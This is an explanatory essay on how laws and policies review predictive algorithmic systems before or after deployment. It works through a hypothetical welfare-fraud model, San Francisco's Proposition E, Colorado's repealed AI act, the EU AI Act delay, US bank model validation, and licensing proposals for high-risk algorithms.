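# Mandatory and Advisory Review of Algorithmic Systems, Before and After Deployment

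## What review before deployment does, and what a conversion changes

Algorithmic review means checking whether software that scores, ranks or flags people is lawful, accurate and fair enough to use. Some laws and policies require this check before an agency or company may use the software. Others allow the software to be used first and its results reviewed later, often by someone who can only make recommendations. Legislators sometimes replace the first kind of rule with the second, a change called a conversion here. San Francisco and Colorado have both rewritten such rules, and people disagree about how much protection a conversion removes.

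The software in dispute is usually a predictive system, which estimates something unknown about a person or case, such as a risk of fraud or illness, to guide a decision. It need not make the decision itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs such software in Canadian federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Tobin-Miyaji, in *Assessing the Assessments*, a report for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, explains that the definition is this broad because people tend to over-rely on automated output, and an official who nominally decides may only confirm the score.

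### A model that ranks welfare applications

In a hypothetical city, the welfare office receives 10,000 applications a year and has enough investigators to check 500 for fraud. Staff used to choose the 500 based on tip-offs and hunches. The city now pays a company to build a model. The company collects the records of past investigations, each marked "fraud" or "no fraud", and fits a formula that links the outcome to the household size, rent, changes of address and gaps in employment shown in the application. The model scores every new application, and investigators check the 500 with the highest scores.

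The company is the developer, and the city is the deployer because it uses the system. Deployment begins when the output first affects real decisions, so a three-month trial on live applications counts, whatever the city calls it. An applicant near the top of the pile receives an adverse decision, which is one that denies a person something, takes something away, or puts the person under investigation.

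A reviewer can examine much of this before the system handles a live application. She can ask what the ranking is for and whether any law lets the city use housing or tax records to produce it. She can check whether the training records show that past investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods. She can also measure error rates by group by running the model on old cases that the developer kept out of the training data and counting how many honest applicants it would have sent to an investigator. Suppose it would have sent 30 of every 1,000 honest applicants born in the country and 90 of every 1,000 born abroad. The city then knows, before it has investigated anyone, that honest applicants born abroad would be three times as likely to be investigated. The reviewer can also check whether an appeal reaches a person with the power to overturn the result.

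Existing rules require much the same things. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, on matters such as legal authority, the data, and how easily the department can reverse a decision. An impact assessment is a written analysis of a system's likely effects and safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or GDPR, requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must cover the planned use, whether that use is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the safeguards. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, a public body that deploys a high-risk system must also write down which groups the system will affect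 and what the body will do if the risks materialize, including how it will handle complaints.

Other facts do not exist until the system runs. Documents reviewed before launch cannot show whether investigators will read a file less carefully after seeing a high score, or whether a wrongly flagged applicant will appeal or give up. Next year's applicants may differ from the people in the old records. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate during the development of a system". It tells departments to complete the questionnaire when design starts, again before launch, and then on a schedule for as long as the system runs. A rule can therefore require both prior review (before deployment) and later review (after it).

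### Timing, force and default

A review rule has three features that legislators usually change together but could change separately. Timing is whether the review comes before or after deployment. Force is whether the law requires the deployer to get a review, and whether it requires the deployer to follow the result. The default is whether the system stays off or runs until the reviewer acts, and it also tends to determine who bears the burden of proof.

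The timing of a review does not determine its default, which is what happens to the system if the reviewer does nothing. A system is normally off during a prior review and already running when a later one begins. But a city council could permit the welfare model for twelve months and let the permission lapse unless a reviewer renews it. This review comes after deployment, yet the system stops if the reviewer does nothing. The council could instead give a reviewer some weeks before launch to object, and let the city start the system if no objection comes in that time.

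The GDPR comes close to that second arrangement. Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the data protection regulator before it begins processing if an assessment points to a high risk that the organisation has not dealt with. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, or fourteen for a complex case, to give written advice, and it may also use any of its other powers. The article does not require the organisation to wait for approval. But the GDPR also lets member states require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection. Under the same regulation, one country could therefore require approval before a welfare model is used while another does not.

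| Design | Timing | Force | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before use | Reviewer can refuse | System stays off |
| Required step | Before use | Review must take place; findings do not bind | System stays off |
| Objection period | Before use | Reviewer can refuse until the deadline | System starts at the deadline |
| Prior advice | Before use | None | System starts |
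| Expiring permit | After launch | Reviewer can refuse renewal | System stops when the permit ends |
| Later binding review | After launch | Reviewer can order a stop | System keeps running |
| Later advice | After launch | None | System keeps running |

The example below applies four of these designs to the welfare model, assuming it has the flaw described above, a threefold risk for honest applicants born abroad.

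When deployment requires approval, the city submits its file, and the reviewer sees the 30 and the 90 and refuses. No applicant has been investigated because of the model. Applicants are just as safe if she never acts on the file, but the city then also misses any fraud that a sound model would have caught.

If review is a required step, the office commissions one and the expert reports the gap. The office can then lawfully publish the report, add that a human investigator will look at every case anyway, and launch in January. If it launched without a report, an applicant's lawyer could challenge the deployment on that ground alone, without proving bias, provided the law let the applicant sue.

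If binding review comes only after deployment, the office can launch in January with no report. At the start of October, a regulator discovers that the report is missing and orders the city to switch the model off. Future applicants are then as well protected as they would have been if the model had needed approval before launch. But by then investigators have opened about 375 files, and someone has to go back through them.

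Advisory review after deployment follows the same schedule. In October a panel of experts reports the gap and recommends that the office stop using the model. The office acknowledges the report and keeps using it. The report has an effect only if a newspaper, a council member or the head of the office takes it up. If the panel never meets, the model stays in use and nobody has broken a rule.

### A required step, a power to refuse, and advice

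People often use "mandatory" for both required review and required approval. A mandatory review is one that the deployer must complete before it may lawfully use the system. Lawyers also call it procedural, because the law requires the step and not a particular result. Approval is a mandatory review in which the reviewer can also prohibit the system's use. If a review is advisory, the deployer may ignore the findings, or skip the review, without legal consequence. A deployer can therefore use a system despite a bad report if the review is advisory or if it is mandatory but doesn't require approval, but it can lawfully use the system with no report only if the review is advisory.

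Canada uses both the required step and approval. Its questionnaire assigns each project to one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, qualified experts must review any system at level 2 or above, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary before launch. The department chooses the experts, who can embarrass it but cannot veto the launch. It may decline a recommendation and give its reasons. A senior official considers the report and the department's response before the launch.

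The directive sets approval requirements separately. In the 2023 text, levels 1 and 2 need no approval, level 3 needs approval from the deputy head, and level 4 needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists further amendments in June 2025 on transparency, senior-level accountability and testing. The deputy head is the department's most senior official, so at level 3 the department in effect gives itself permission, and only at level 4 can someone outside it refuse. Calling a breach "unlawful" needs some care because the directive is a government policy, not a statute, and leaves the consequences of a breach largely to the Treasury Board.

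A required review can prompt repairs even without a veto, because a department that must publish a damning review before launch has a reason to fix the fault first. The guide likewise describes "major issues" as ones that often call for substantial changes before the system can start. However, the department picks the reviewers and, if it withholds the full report, writes the summary, though it must consult the reviewer on the wording. The review's value therefore probably depends largely on the reviewer's independence.

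### Who does the reviewing

The reviewer may be the deployer itself, an outside auditor, a regulator or an elected body. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across industries, starts from the usual division into first-party audits (by the company itself), second-party audits (by a customer or other contract partner) and third-party audits (by an ostensibly independent body). Whatever the label, it counts reviewers as external only if they have no job or contract with the organisation under review. A consultant whom the city hires to examine the welfare model may call herself a third party, but she is not external by this test.

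Each reviewer is also suited to a different task. An auditor can measure the gap between 30 and 90 and compare it with a standard, but she has no mandate to decide whether a city should rank poor people by suspicion at all. An elected council has that mandate, though few council members could check an error rate. Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk-based rules are typically built on the assumption that someone will adopt the technology and then try to fix it, which leaves out the option of not using it. If she is right, technicians who review a system before deployment may be early enough to stop it and still never consider doing so.

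Organisations most often review their own systems. Raji and colleagues found that mainstream versions of the impact assessment leave the work to the assessed organisation, and they warn that staff and hired consultants cannot examine a system properly when their employer or client would rather they did not. The AI Act, for example, has a category for systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). This is the closest category to the welfare model, though whether a tool that only selects files for checking belongs there is open to argument. For this category, the provider (roughly the developer) checks its own compliance without an outside certifier, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The city then writes its own assessment of the effect on people's rights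 and notifies a public authority of the results, but Article 27 includes no step at which that authority approves them. The welfare model could therefore pass two mandatory prior reviews without anyone outside the company and the city examining it. The European Union's amendment of July 2026 kept this self-checking and applies the underlying requirements to such systems from 2 December 2027.

Self-assessment can also decide how much further review a system gets. Suppose a Canadian federal department built a model like the city's and its answers earned 88 of the 169 possible risk points. That is 52%, which puts the model at level 3 and requires the deputy head's approval. If the department's answers on safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the scoring rules take 15% off the risk score. The score falls to about 44%, which is level 2, and under the 2023 text the model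 no longer needs that approval. The instructions also tell a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk makes the project look safer. Peer review is a safeguard because reviewers must check the level, but a project that scores itself at level 1 does not get peer reviewed. An official quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* said that the assessments had improved over five years but acknowledged that they varied in quality.

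A conversion may therefore remove less than its critics say. If the old rule only required deployers to complete a self-assessment form, repealing it removes no independent scrutiny. It does remove the duty to assess a system before launch and, where the rule required publication, a dated record that outsiders could use. Repealing a council's power to refuse a system removes far more, though newspapers may well describe both changes as the end of mandatory review.

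When lawmakers convert a mandatory prior review into later advice, it can be hard to tell which losses come from the change of timing, which from the loss of force, and which from letting the system run until someone acts. Suppose the invented council gives up its power of approval and sets up an expert panel that reports once a year and can only advise. This changes timing, force and default together. Twelve months later, investigators have opened 500 files, and the panel discovers the gap. The lateness of the review, which opponents will blame, is only one possible cause. A regulator with the power to stop the model would have held the number to about 40 by reviewing it after one month, while a prior report that the office was free to ignore might have spared nobody. A council that kept its power of approval but never considered the model would have spared all 500 applicants without noticing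 the flaw, because the model could not have run without approval.

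## Laws that moved or weakened the review: San Francisco, Colorado, the European Union and US banking

The wording of San Francisco's rule change makes it the most useful of the four for separating timing, force and default. Voters changed the timing and the default but left the city legislature its power to refuse. Most of the tools concerned are cameras, trackers and devices that copy data from phones. These tools record things rather than predict them, so the case cannot show how a review would have dealt with a biased score.

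### San Francisco before and after Proposition E

Chapter 19B of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), added by amendment in 2019, requires city departments to get the Board's approval before they acquire or use surveillance technology. The Board, the city's elected eleven-member legislature, reasoned in part that enforceable safeguards must be in place "before any surveillance technology is deployed". A department needs approval even to apply for a grant to buy a device, and it needs fresh approval to use an approved device for a new purpose or in a new place. The definition of surveillance technology includes software "designed to forecast criminal activity or criminality", so predictive policing programs need approval, as cameras do.

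Under the 2019 procedure, the department first wrote an impact report on how the device works, where it might be used, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties. The Committee on Information Technology, which advises the city on technology, then drafted a policy, held a public hearing and made a non-binding recommendation that the Board adopt, change or reject it. The department could not use the device until the Board approved, and the Board could approve only if it found that the benefits outweighed the costs, that the policy would safeguard civil rights, and that the device's uses would not burden any community more than others.

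The law had exceptions. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office of how the city had applied the law, explains that departments may use an unapproved device in a life-threatening emergency but must stop within seven days. The district attorney and the sheriff can largely exempt themselves by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations. Departments could also keep using surveillance technology they already had in 2019 until the Board decided on it.

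Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024 by 54.09% to 45.91%, added a much larger exception for the police. The vote figures come from *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026), a post by GrowSF, a local campaign group that favours these tools. Under the legal text, published by the San Francisco Department of Elections as *Proposition E*, the police may acquire and use a surveillance technology if they submit a policy to the Board within a year. They may keep using it after that year "unless the Board adopts an ordinance that disapproves the Policy".

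The police now lose the permission if they submit no policy within the year, but they keep it indefinitely if they submit one and the Board never votes on it. An expiring permit would have given the police the same trial year. The only difference would have been that the permission ended if the Board had not voted by the end of that year.

The change also shifts the burden of finding votes. An ordinance needs six of the eleven supervisors. Under the 2019 rule, supporters of a device needed those six votes before the police could start using it. Now opponents need six to make the police stop, so a five-to-five split with one supervisor absent leaves the device in use. The mayor can also veto an ordinance, and the Board needs eight votes to override. A mayor can therefore keep a device in use against the votes of seven supervisors, whereas before 2024 no mayor could introduce one without the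 Board's approval.

Another clause of Proposition E may have made it even harder to stop a device. It bars the city from imposing new restrictions on police technology without the Board's approval, which requires eight votes until 1 January 2027. It is unclear from the text whether disapproving a device's policy counts as a new restriction. If it does, opponents have needed eight votes from the start, with or without a veto.

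The police also control when the review begins. According to the measure's heading, they can use a technology for "at least one year" before the Board may disapprove the policy. A department that wants a long trial can wait until the eleventh month to submit anything.

The review's legal force has changed little, though, for devices under this rule. The Board can still refuse a device, and its refusal binds the police. Proposition E replaced approval before use with binding review afterward.

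### The GPS trackers

The police have since taken one kind of device through the whole procedure. Local News Matters (2026) describes the product, StarChase, as a launcher on the front of a police car that fires a sticky GPS tag at a suspect's vehicle, so officers can follow the signal instead of continuing a dangerous chase.

The approving ordinance, published as the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2026), records most of the history. An advisory panel on privacy held public hearings on 27 June and 19 July 2024. The Committee on Information Technology held a hearing on 19 September and recommended that the Board adopt the policy. On 22 October the police issued the order that began the pilot. Committee minutes of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026) show that the proposed ordinance reached the Rules Committee on 30 September 2025, about three weeks before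 the pilot's first anniversary. The Rules Committee sent it to the Board without a recommendation on 2 March 2026, and the Board gave final approval on 7 April by 9 votes to 1, with one member excused.

The final vote came 532 days after the pilot order, and Proposition E did not require the police to stop using the trackers at any point in that time. The 2019 rule would have barred them from using the trackers until the vote, although it would also have given them more reason to send the policy to the Board promptly. A permit that expired one year after the order would have made them stop for the last 167 days, while the Board finished.

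The public review before deployment was advisory in this case. The hearings took place in summer 2024, before the pilot, and the decision that could bind the police came afterwards. Proposition E did not require the hearings to come before the pilot. The committee's hearing is a condition for the Board's approval, so the police could apparently have started the pilot first and gone to the committee later in the year.

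Because the Board approved the trackers, the old rule would only have delayed their use. The trackers may have stopped some dangerous chases during those 532 days, which they could not have done under the old rule. A pilot can also give a legislature better evidence than a forecast can, and the police order required officers to report on each use. But the Board's findings restate the three legal tests and include no figures from the pilot, so the ordinance doesn't show how much the supervisors learned from it.

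The ordinance that the Board was voting on lets the police continue using the trackers unless the Board disapproves. Local News Matters instead reported that after one year the Board "must take action" on a policy that would allow continued use, which implies that permission would otherwise expire.

### Drones, street cameras and older devices

The one-year rule covers only part of what the police use. Four rules now apply, depending on the device.

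| Police technology | Who decides | When | If that body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New devices, such as GPS trackers | Board of Supervisors | After up to a year of use | Police keep using it |
| Drones | Board of Supervisors, under state law | Before use, with a yearly review | Drones stay grounded until first approval |
| Fixed street cameras | Chief of police | Before installation | No camera |
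| Devices already in use in 2019 | Board of Supervisors | After use, with no deadline | Police keep using it |

Drones have drawn the most attention because the police now fly them so often. In *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*, the Spanish version of a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Lipton and Hussain (2026) count about 350 flights in 2024, more than 1,100 from January to August 2025 (about 140 a month), and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026 (about 700 a month). Melendez and Myers (2026) found a similar rise in the flight logs they analysed for a local television report, *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, with more than 100 flights a month by spring 2025 and more than 600 in February 2026.

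The one-year rule does not apply to drones, so it cannot account for this growth. Proposition E removed police drones from Chapter 19B, and a 2021 state law, AB 481, governs them instead. AB 481 classes drones as military equipment and requires a local legislature to approve a policy before the police use them. The San Francisco Police Department accepts that the law applies to it, and cites AB 481 in the first paragraph of a draft order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026). The Board approved a drone policy under AB 481 on 24 September 2024, by 9 votes to 2. The ordinance, published as the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), also requires the Board to review its approval every year and decide whether to renew it. On paper, drones face a stricter rule than the trackers do.

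Gazetteer SF (2024), a local news site, reported that the police bought six drones for about $35,000 in May 2024 and first flew them that month, about four months before the Board gave its approval.

There is also a dispute over whether later flights stayed within what the Board approved. The San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter opposing a new police drone policy, argues that the 2024 approval did not include patrol among its permitted purposes, yet the police reported patrol flights in 2025. The Board unanimously accepted the police report in June 2026. The office replies that state law requires an ordinance passed beforehand, and that the Board cannot approve new uses afterwards by resolution. The office represents criminal defendants and is a party to the dispute, so its reading of the law is an advocate's. But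 the dispute shows how prior approval can become later review without a change in the statute, if a legislature responds to an unapproved use by accepting the report on it.

San Francisco is still working on its drone rules. Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* that the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, voted 5 to 1 on 14 October to advance a new policy. It would ban "general surveillance" by drone and require a warrant to look into a home or enclosed yard. The Board must also approve the policy.

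The flight figures cover a year in which use grew about fivefold while the law still required prior approval, so they cannot show what happens when a city gives up that requirement. They also do not measure harm, since a flight to find a missing child and a flight over a protest count equally.

Proposition E changed who reviews fixed street cameras. Previously, the Police Commission could approve a camera only after a public hearing, and only if it found substantial crime at the location, a deterrent effect that outweighed the community's concerns, and significant local support. Now the chief of police decides, after a community meeting and after reading a summary of what people said there. The review is still mandatory, still comes before deployment, and has the same default, but the department that wants the camera now makes the decision. This weakens the review in a way that comparing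 only timing, force and default would not show.

The devices that departments already had in 2019 provide the closest test of the default, because the original law let departments keep using them until the Board acted, though it required them to submit policies within 180 days. Six years later, the Controller's Office found that 31 such technologies still had no approved policy, 22 of them belonging to the police. The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) lists 24 technologies, 23 of them police devices, on which departments had made no progress by September 2025. By then the Board had approved 58 policies covering 93 technologies.

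A department that already has a device lacks the incentive to finish the paperwork that it would have if it could not buy the device until the Board voted. That probably explains some of the backlog, but it cannot explain all of it, because the committee told the auditors that it had many policies to process, needed legal review for them, and had one full-time employee to administer the law. The police also own many of the more sensitive devices, including tools for breaking into locked phones, and may have been reluctant to describe them in public under any rule.

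The Board responded with an amendment in December 2024, published as the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024), that deleted the 180-day limit and let departments keep using the older devices until the Board passes an ordinance on them. The amendment also moved policy drafting from the committee to the departments and cut their device reports from one a year to one every two years. In exchange, committee staff must publish the state of the backlog every six months, including the number of technologies the police are using under Proposition E. The September 2025 report quotes that requirement but gives no separate number for those technologies.

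### Colorado removes an assessment, and California adds one

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024. It covered artificial intelligence that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. A company that used such a system had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, run a risk management programme, and complete an impact assessment for each system.

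The act did not clearly make that assessment a prior review, though both sides tend to treat it as one. It required any company that deployed a high-risk system on or after the act's starting date to complete an assessment, then to repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It did not say that the first assessment had to be finished before deployment. The drafters did set such a deadline for notice, requiring the company to tell people about the system no later than the time of deployment. A cautious company would still have done the assessment first, if only to show that it had taken reasonable care.

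The act did not require anyone outside the company to approve the assessment. The company would keep it on file, and the attorney general could demand a copy. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk-management framework. The review was therefore mandatory, but the deployer conducted it, and the system would run unless the attorney general intervened.

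Senate Bill 26-189 replaced all this. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the assessments, risk programmes and general duty of care, and requires companies to tell people that an automated system is in use, explain adverse decisions, let people correct wrong data, and provide human review.

The 2024 act already contained a version of each of these protections, which apply to one person at a time. The legislature kept them but dropped the act's duties to examine the system as a whole.

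Suppose a Colorado employer's screening software wrongly rejects 30 of every 1,000 qualified applicants born in the United States and 90 of every 1,000 born abroad. The 2024 act would have required the employer to analyse whether the software posed a risk of discrimination, and a competent analysis would have found the gap. Under the new act, a rejected applicant can learn why the software rejected her and correct a wrong date in her work history. But her file may contain no errors, and an explanation of her own case would not show her that the software wrongly rejects applicants born abroad three times as often.

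Colorado abolished the duty to make assessments rather than making them advisory, though companies may still make them if they wish. As before, companies can deploy a system without waiting for permission. The new review of individual decisions comes later than an assessment would have, but it is mandatory.

There is no evidence on how the change affected people, because the old act never took effect. Any claim that its assessments worked, or that they ruined small companies, is therefore a prediction. The legislature first set the act's starting date at 1 February 2026 and then postponed it to 30 June 2026. The governor signed the replacement less than seven weeks before that date.

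California is moving in the opposite direction. Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency require a business to assess the risks in writing before it starts using automated technology for significant decisions. Businesses that were already doing so when the rules came into force at the start of 2026 have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The rules also contain duties similar to those in Colorado's new act, which take effect on the same day, 1 January 2027. Businesses must give notice before using the technology, offer a way to opt out in many cases, and explain how the technology reached a decision if the person asks.

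California requires businesses to do these assessments, certify that they have done them and hand them over on request, but the agency does not approve them and has no power to refuse. An employer that introduces the same screening software in both states in 2027 will have to assess it before using it in California but not in Colorado. In a few years, that difference may allow the comparison that Colorado's repeal made impossible, although employers in the two states differ in other ways, and a company that operates in both may assess the software once for everyone.

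### The European Union's postponement

The European Union's amendment of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the force or default of the provider's own check and the public body's assessment, or their timing relative to deployment.

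For some systems, the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. A transitional rule in the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off moved together with the start of the duties, so the exemption also covers systems launched in the added months.

Under the original dates, a private company introducing a credit-scoring model in the autumn of 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements first. Under the new dates, it can launch without meeting them and keep using the model indefinitely, as long as it does not significantly redesign it. A competitor that launches the same model in January 2028 must comply before launch. Systems intended for use by public bodies, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, so a city that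 launched a welfare model in late 2027 would have less than three years to comply.

Under this act, the postponement therefore has the same effect as a repeal for the private company's model, although the GDPR still requires an impact assessment. The transitional rule also gives companies a reason to launch before the cut-off and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even those that would fix an error.

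The act requires providers to register high-risk systems in a public EU database before putting them on the market. A provider must also register a system that falls in one of the listed areas but that the provider has decided is not high-risk. This second requirement matters to outsiders because the provider makes that decision alone, and the entry may be the only sign of it. In a separate dispute, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to abolish the second requirement, and the Council, which represents the member states, restored it in its negotiating text.

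### Model validation at US banks

Banks were testing predictive systems under official guidance long before legislatures wrote laws about artificial intelligence. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator jointly issued SR 11-7, a letter on the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The letter covered models for credit scoring, pricing and capital. Its main safeguard was validation, or testing whether a model performs as intended. People who had not built the model and had no stake in it were to do much of the testing, and they needed enough standing in the bank for their objections to count.

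SR 11-7 tied the amount of testing before first use to the model's risk. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under tight limits, until it had fixed them. A bank that could not test properly in advance, for example because it had too little data, was to record this and compensate with other controls. After deployment, banks were to keep monitoring their models and review them at least once a year.

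SR 11-7 was guidance, however. The Federal Reserve confirmed in a 2021 rule that its supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners should not criticise a bank for "violating" it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is also guidance. The replacement did not remove a legal duty, because formally banks had never been legally required to follow the old letter.

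SR 11-7 nevertheless had more influence than its legal status suggests. Examiners visit large banks constantly, and they can object to an unsafe practice whether or not a letter mentions it. A bank that used an untested credit model could expect examiners to question it closely, and large banks built departments to answer those questions. If those departments shrink under SR 26-2, the cause will be a change in what banks expect examiners to ask, rather than a difference in the two letters' legal force.

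## The case for mandatory review before deployment

San Francisco's police can now use most new devices until the Board of Supervisors objects, and from 2027 Colorado's employers can use hiring software without assessing it. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose instead that high-risk systems be unlawful to sell or use by default, until the developer has shown a public authority that they are accurate, fair and legally grounded.

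### Unlawful until justified

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system works. Suppose the city with the welfare-fraud model never measured its error rates. If the law lets the city launch anyway, an applicant who suspects bias must obtain the results for thousands of other people to prove it. If the law presumes the model unlawful, the missing measurement counts against the developer, and the model stays off until someone measures the error rates. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, missing information counts in a department's favor, since a department that does not know an answer picks the lowest score.

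Malgieri and Pasquale doubt that later enforcement alone can protect people adequately. Regulators have far less money and expertise than the companies they supervise, and a company that expects a small fine can treat it as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the AI companion app Replika, some users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale assert the point about fines more than they demonstrate it. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, which few companies would ignore if they expected to pay.

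The developer would have to satisfy requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. In the proposal, the details of these requirements come from the GDPR's general principles. For the welfare model, the company would have to show that the law lets the city use housing and tax records for this purpose, that the model needs each item of data, and that the records are up to date. It would also have to show that the model was not built for another purpose, such as judging credit risk, and then reused on welfare applicants. Finally, it would need evidence that both the data and the scores are accurate, and that applicants can challenge a result in practice.

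Justifying an algorithm's score is different from explaining it. An explanation might be that three changes of address raised an applicant's fraud score. To justify the score, the city would have to show that it may lawfully count changes of address, and that counting them identifies fraud and not just poverty.

They are less definite about who receives the proof. *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), an earlier working paper, has the developer assess the risk itself and seek approval from a regulator, such as a data protection authority, only if it finds the risk is high. Canada's system already shows the weakness of this approach, since a team that rates its own project as low-risk avoids further review. The 2023 article relies instead on the draft AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which a developer cannot shorten. In places, though, the article would extend the duty to every AI system.

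A developer that fails to justify its system would get no licence, and using the system would be illegal. The authority could license one use of a system and refuse another. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research that linked tiny tremors in people's mouse movements to searches about Parkinson's disease. They would license health care providers to draw that inference for early diagnosis but forbid it to a company that wanted to discriminate against the people it identified. They would probably permit face recognition for finding terrorists but not for finding benefits cheats. Licence holders would face audits and perhaps renewals, and the authority would publish the justification or a summary of it. Courts and regulators would keep their existing powers to act after launch.

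Mandatory review before deployment would partly restore older law. Before the GDPR, Italy required its regulator's approval before anyone processed sensitive data, and France required approval for several kinds of high-risk processing, including some that led to decisions about people's social and economic conditions. Before the AI Act was drafted, the GDPR had replaced such national rules with a duty on organizations to assess risks themselves, although it lets countries require approval for some public tasks.

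### What a licensing agency would borrow from drug approval

A presumption of unlawfulness needs a standard for rebutting it, and "not unfair" gives a reviewer little to measure. Tutt (2017) offers sample numbers in *An FDA for Algorithms*. For software that screens job applicants, he borrows a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, under which the group the software favours must not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%.

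The welfare model passes or fails depending on the choice of measure. Of every 1,000 honest applicants in each group, 970 of those born in the country and 910 of those born abroad would not be investigated. Since 910 is about 94% of 970, the model passes a 20% test on this measure. But honest applicants born abroad are three times as likely to be investigated, at 90 per 1,000 compared with 30. An agency that approved the model on the first measure would have followed its standard correctly and missed this disparity.

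Tutt, a US government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, models his proposed agency on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He argues that complex algorithms resemble drugs because even their makers often cannot explain how they work or predict their side effects. Developers of the most dangerous ones would have to show, through studies designed with the agency, that the product is safe and effective for a stated use. Approval would cover only that use. For example, the agency could approve a driving system for highways only and penalise anyone who used it in town. It might also allow a welfare model to select files for checking but not to stop payments.

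His main evidence is the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in other countries. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal trials, and in that time doctors learned that the drug caused severe birth defects. The FDA could keep delaying approval as long as it found the evidence of safety too weak, without having to prove that thalidomide was dangerous.

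Even so, the American manufacturer had already handed out tens of thousands of doses, because the 1938 law let doctors give a new drug to any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. Congress later closed that gap with strict rules for trials. A licensing law for algorithms would have the same gap if it let a city call its first year of live use a pilot.

The thalidomide case also supports review after deployment to some extent. American regulators learned about the birth defects because other countries had already allowed the drug, which harmed thousands of children there. A delay protects people only if someone uses the time to produce evidence, and nobody elsewhere will do that for a welfare model built for one city.

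### Testing the people as well as the model

Agencies often answer doubts about a model by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that rely on such a promise, and found that most of the research contradicts the assumption that such oversight works. People tend to accept wrong advice from a computer, and when they override it, they often make the result worse.

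Police officers in London who checked matches from a live face recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges overrode risk scores more readily, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies do not help much. Training reduces over-reliance on automated advice but does not eliminate it, and in some experiments explaining the algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

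Green suggests that one reason is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He finds a similar contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a score for the risk of reoffending as long as it did not determine the sentence. Such a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

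The evidence is mixed. Green cites a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of their screening tool's errors, and experiments in which people did better when they had to reach a preliminary view before seeing the algorithm's advice. Many of the studies are laboratory experiments, some with members of the public instead of professionals, so they cannot show how the investigators in one welfare office would behave. That uncertainty supports Green's proposal to make each agency find out how its own staff would behave.

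Green would require an agency to publish a report before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The report must first show that the proposed use crosses no "red line". For example, he would ban police face recognition however accurate it became. The report must then show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. Ranking files for checking is mostly prediction, so an algorithm might do it well. Deciding whether to cut off a family's benefits requires weighing the family's circumstances, and he would leave that to people unless research showed that a trustworthy algorithm helped them decide.

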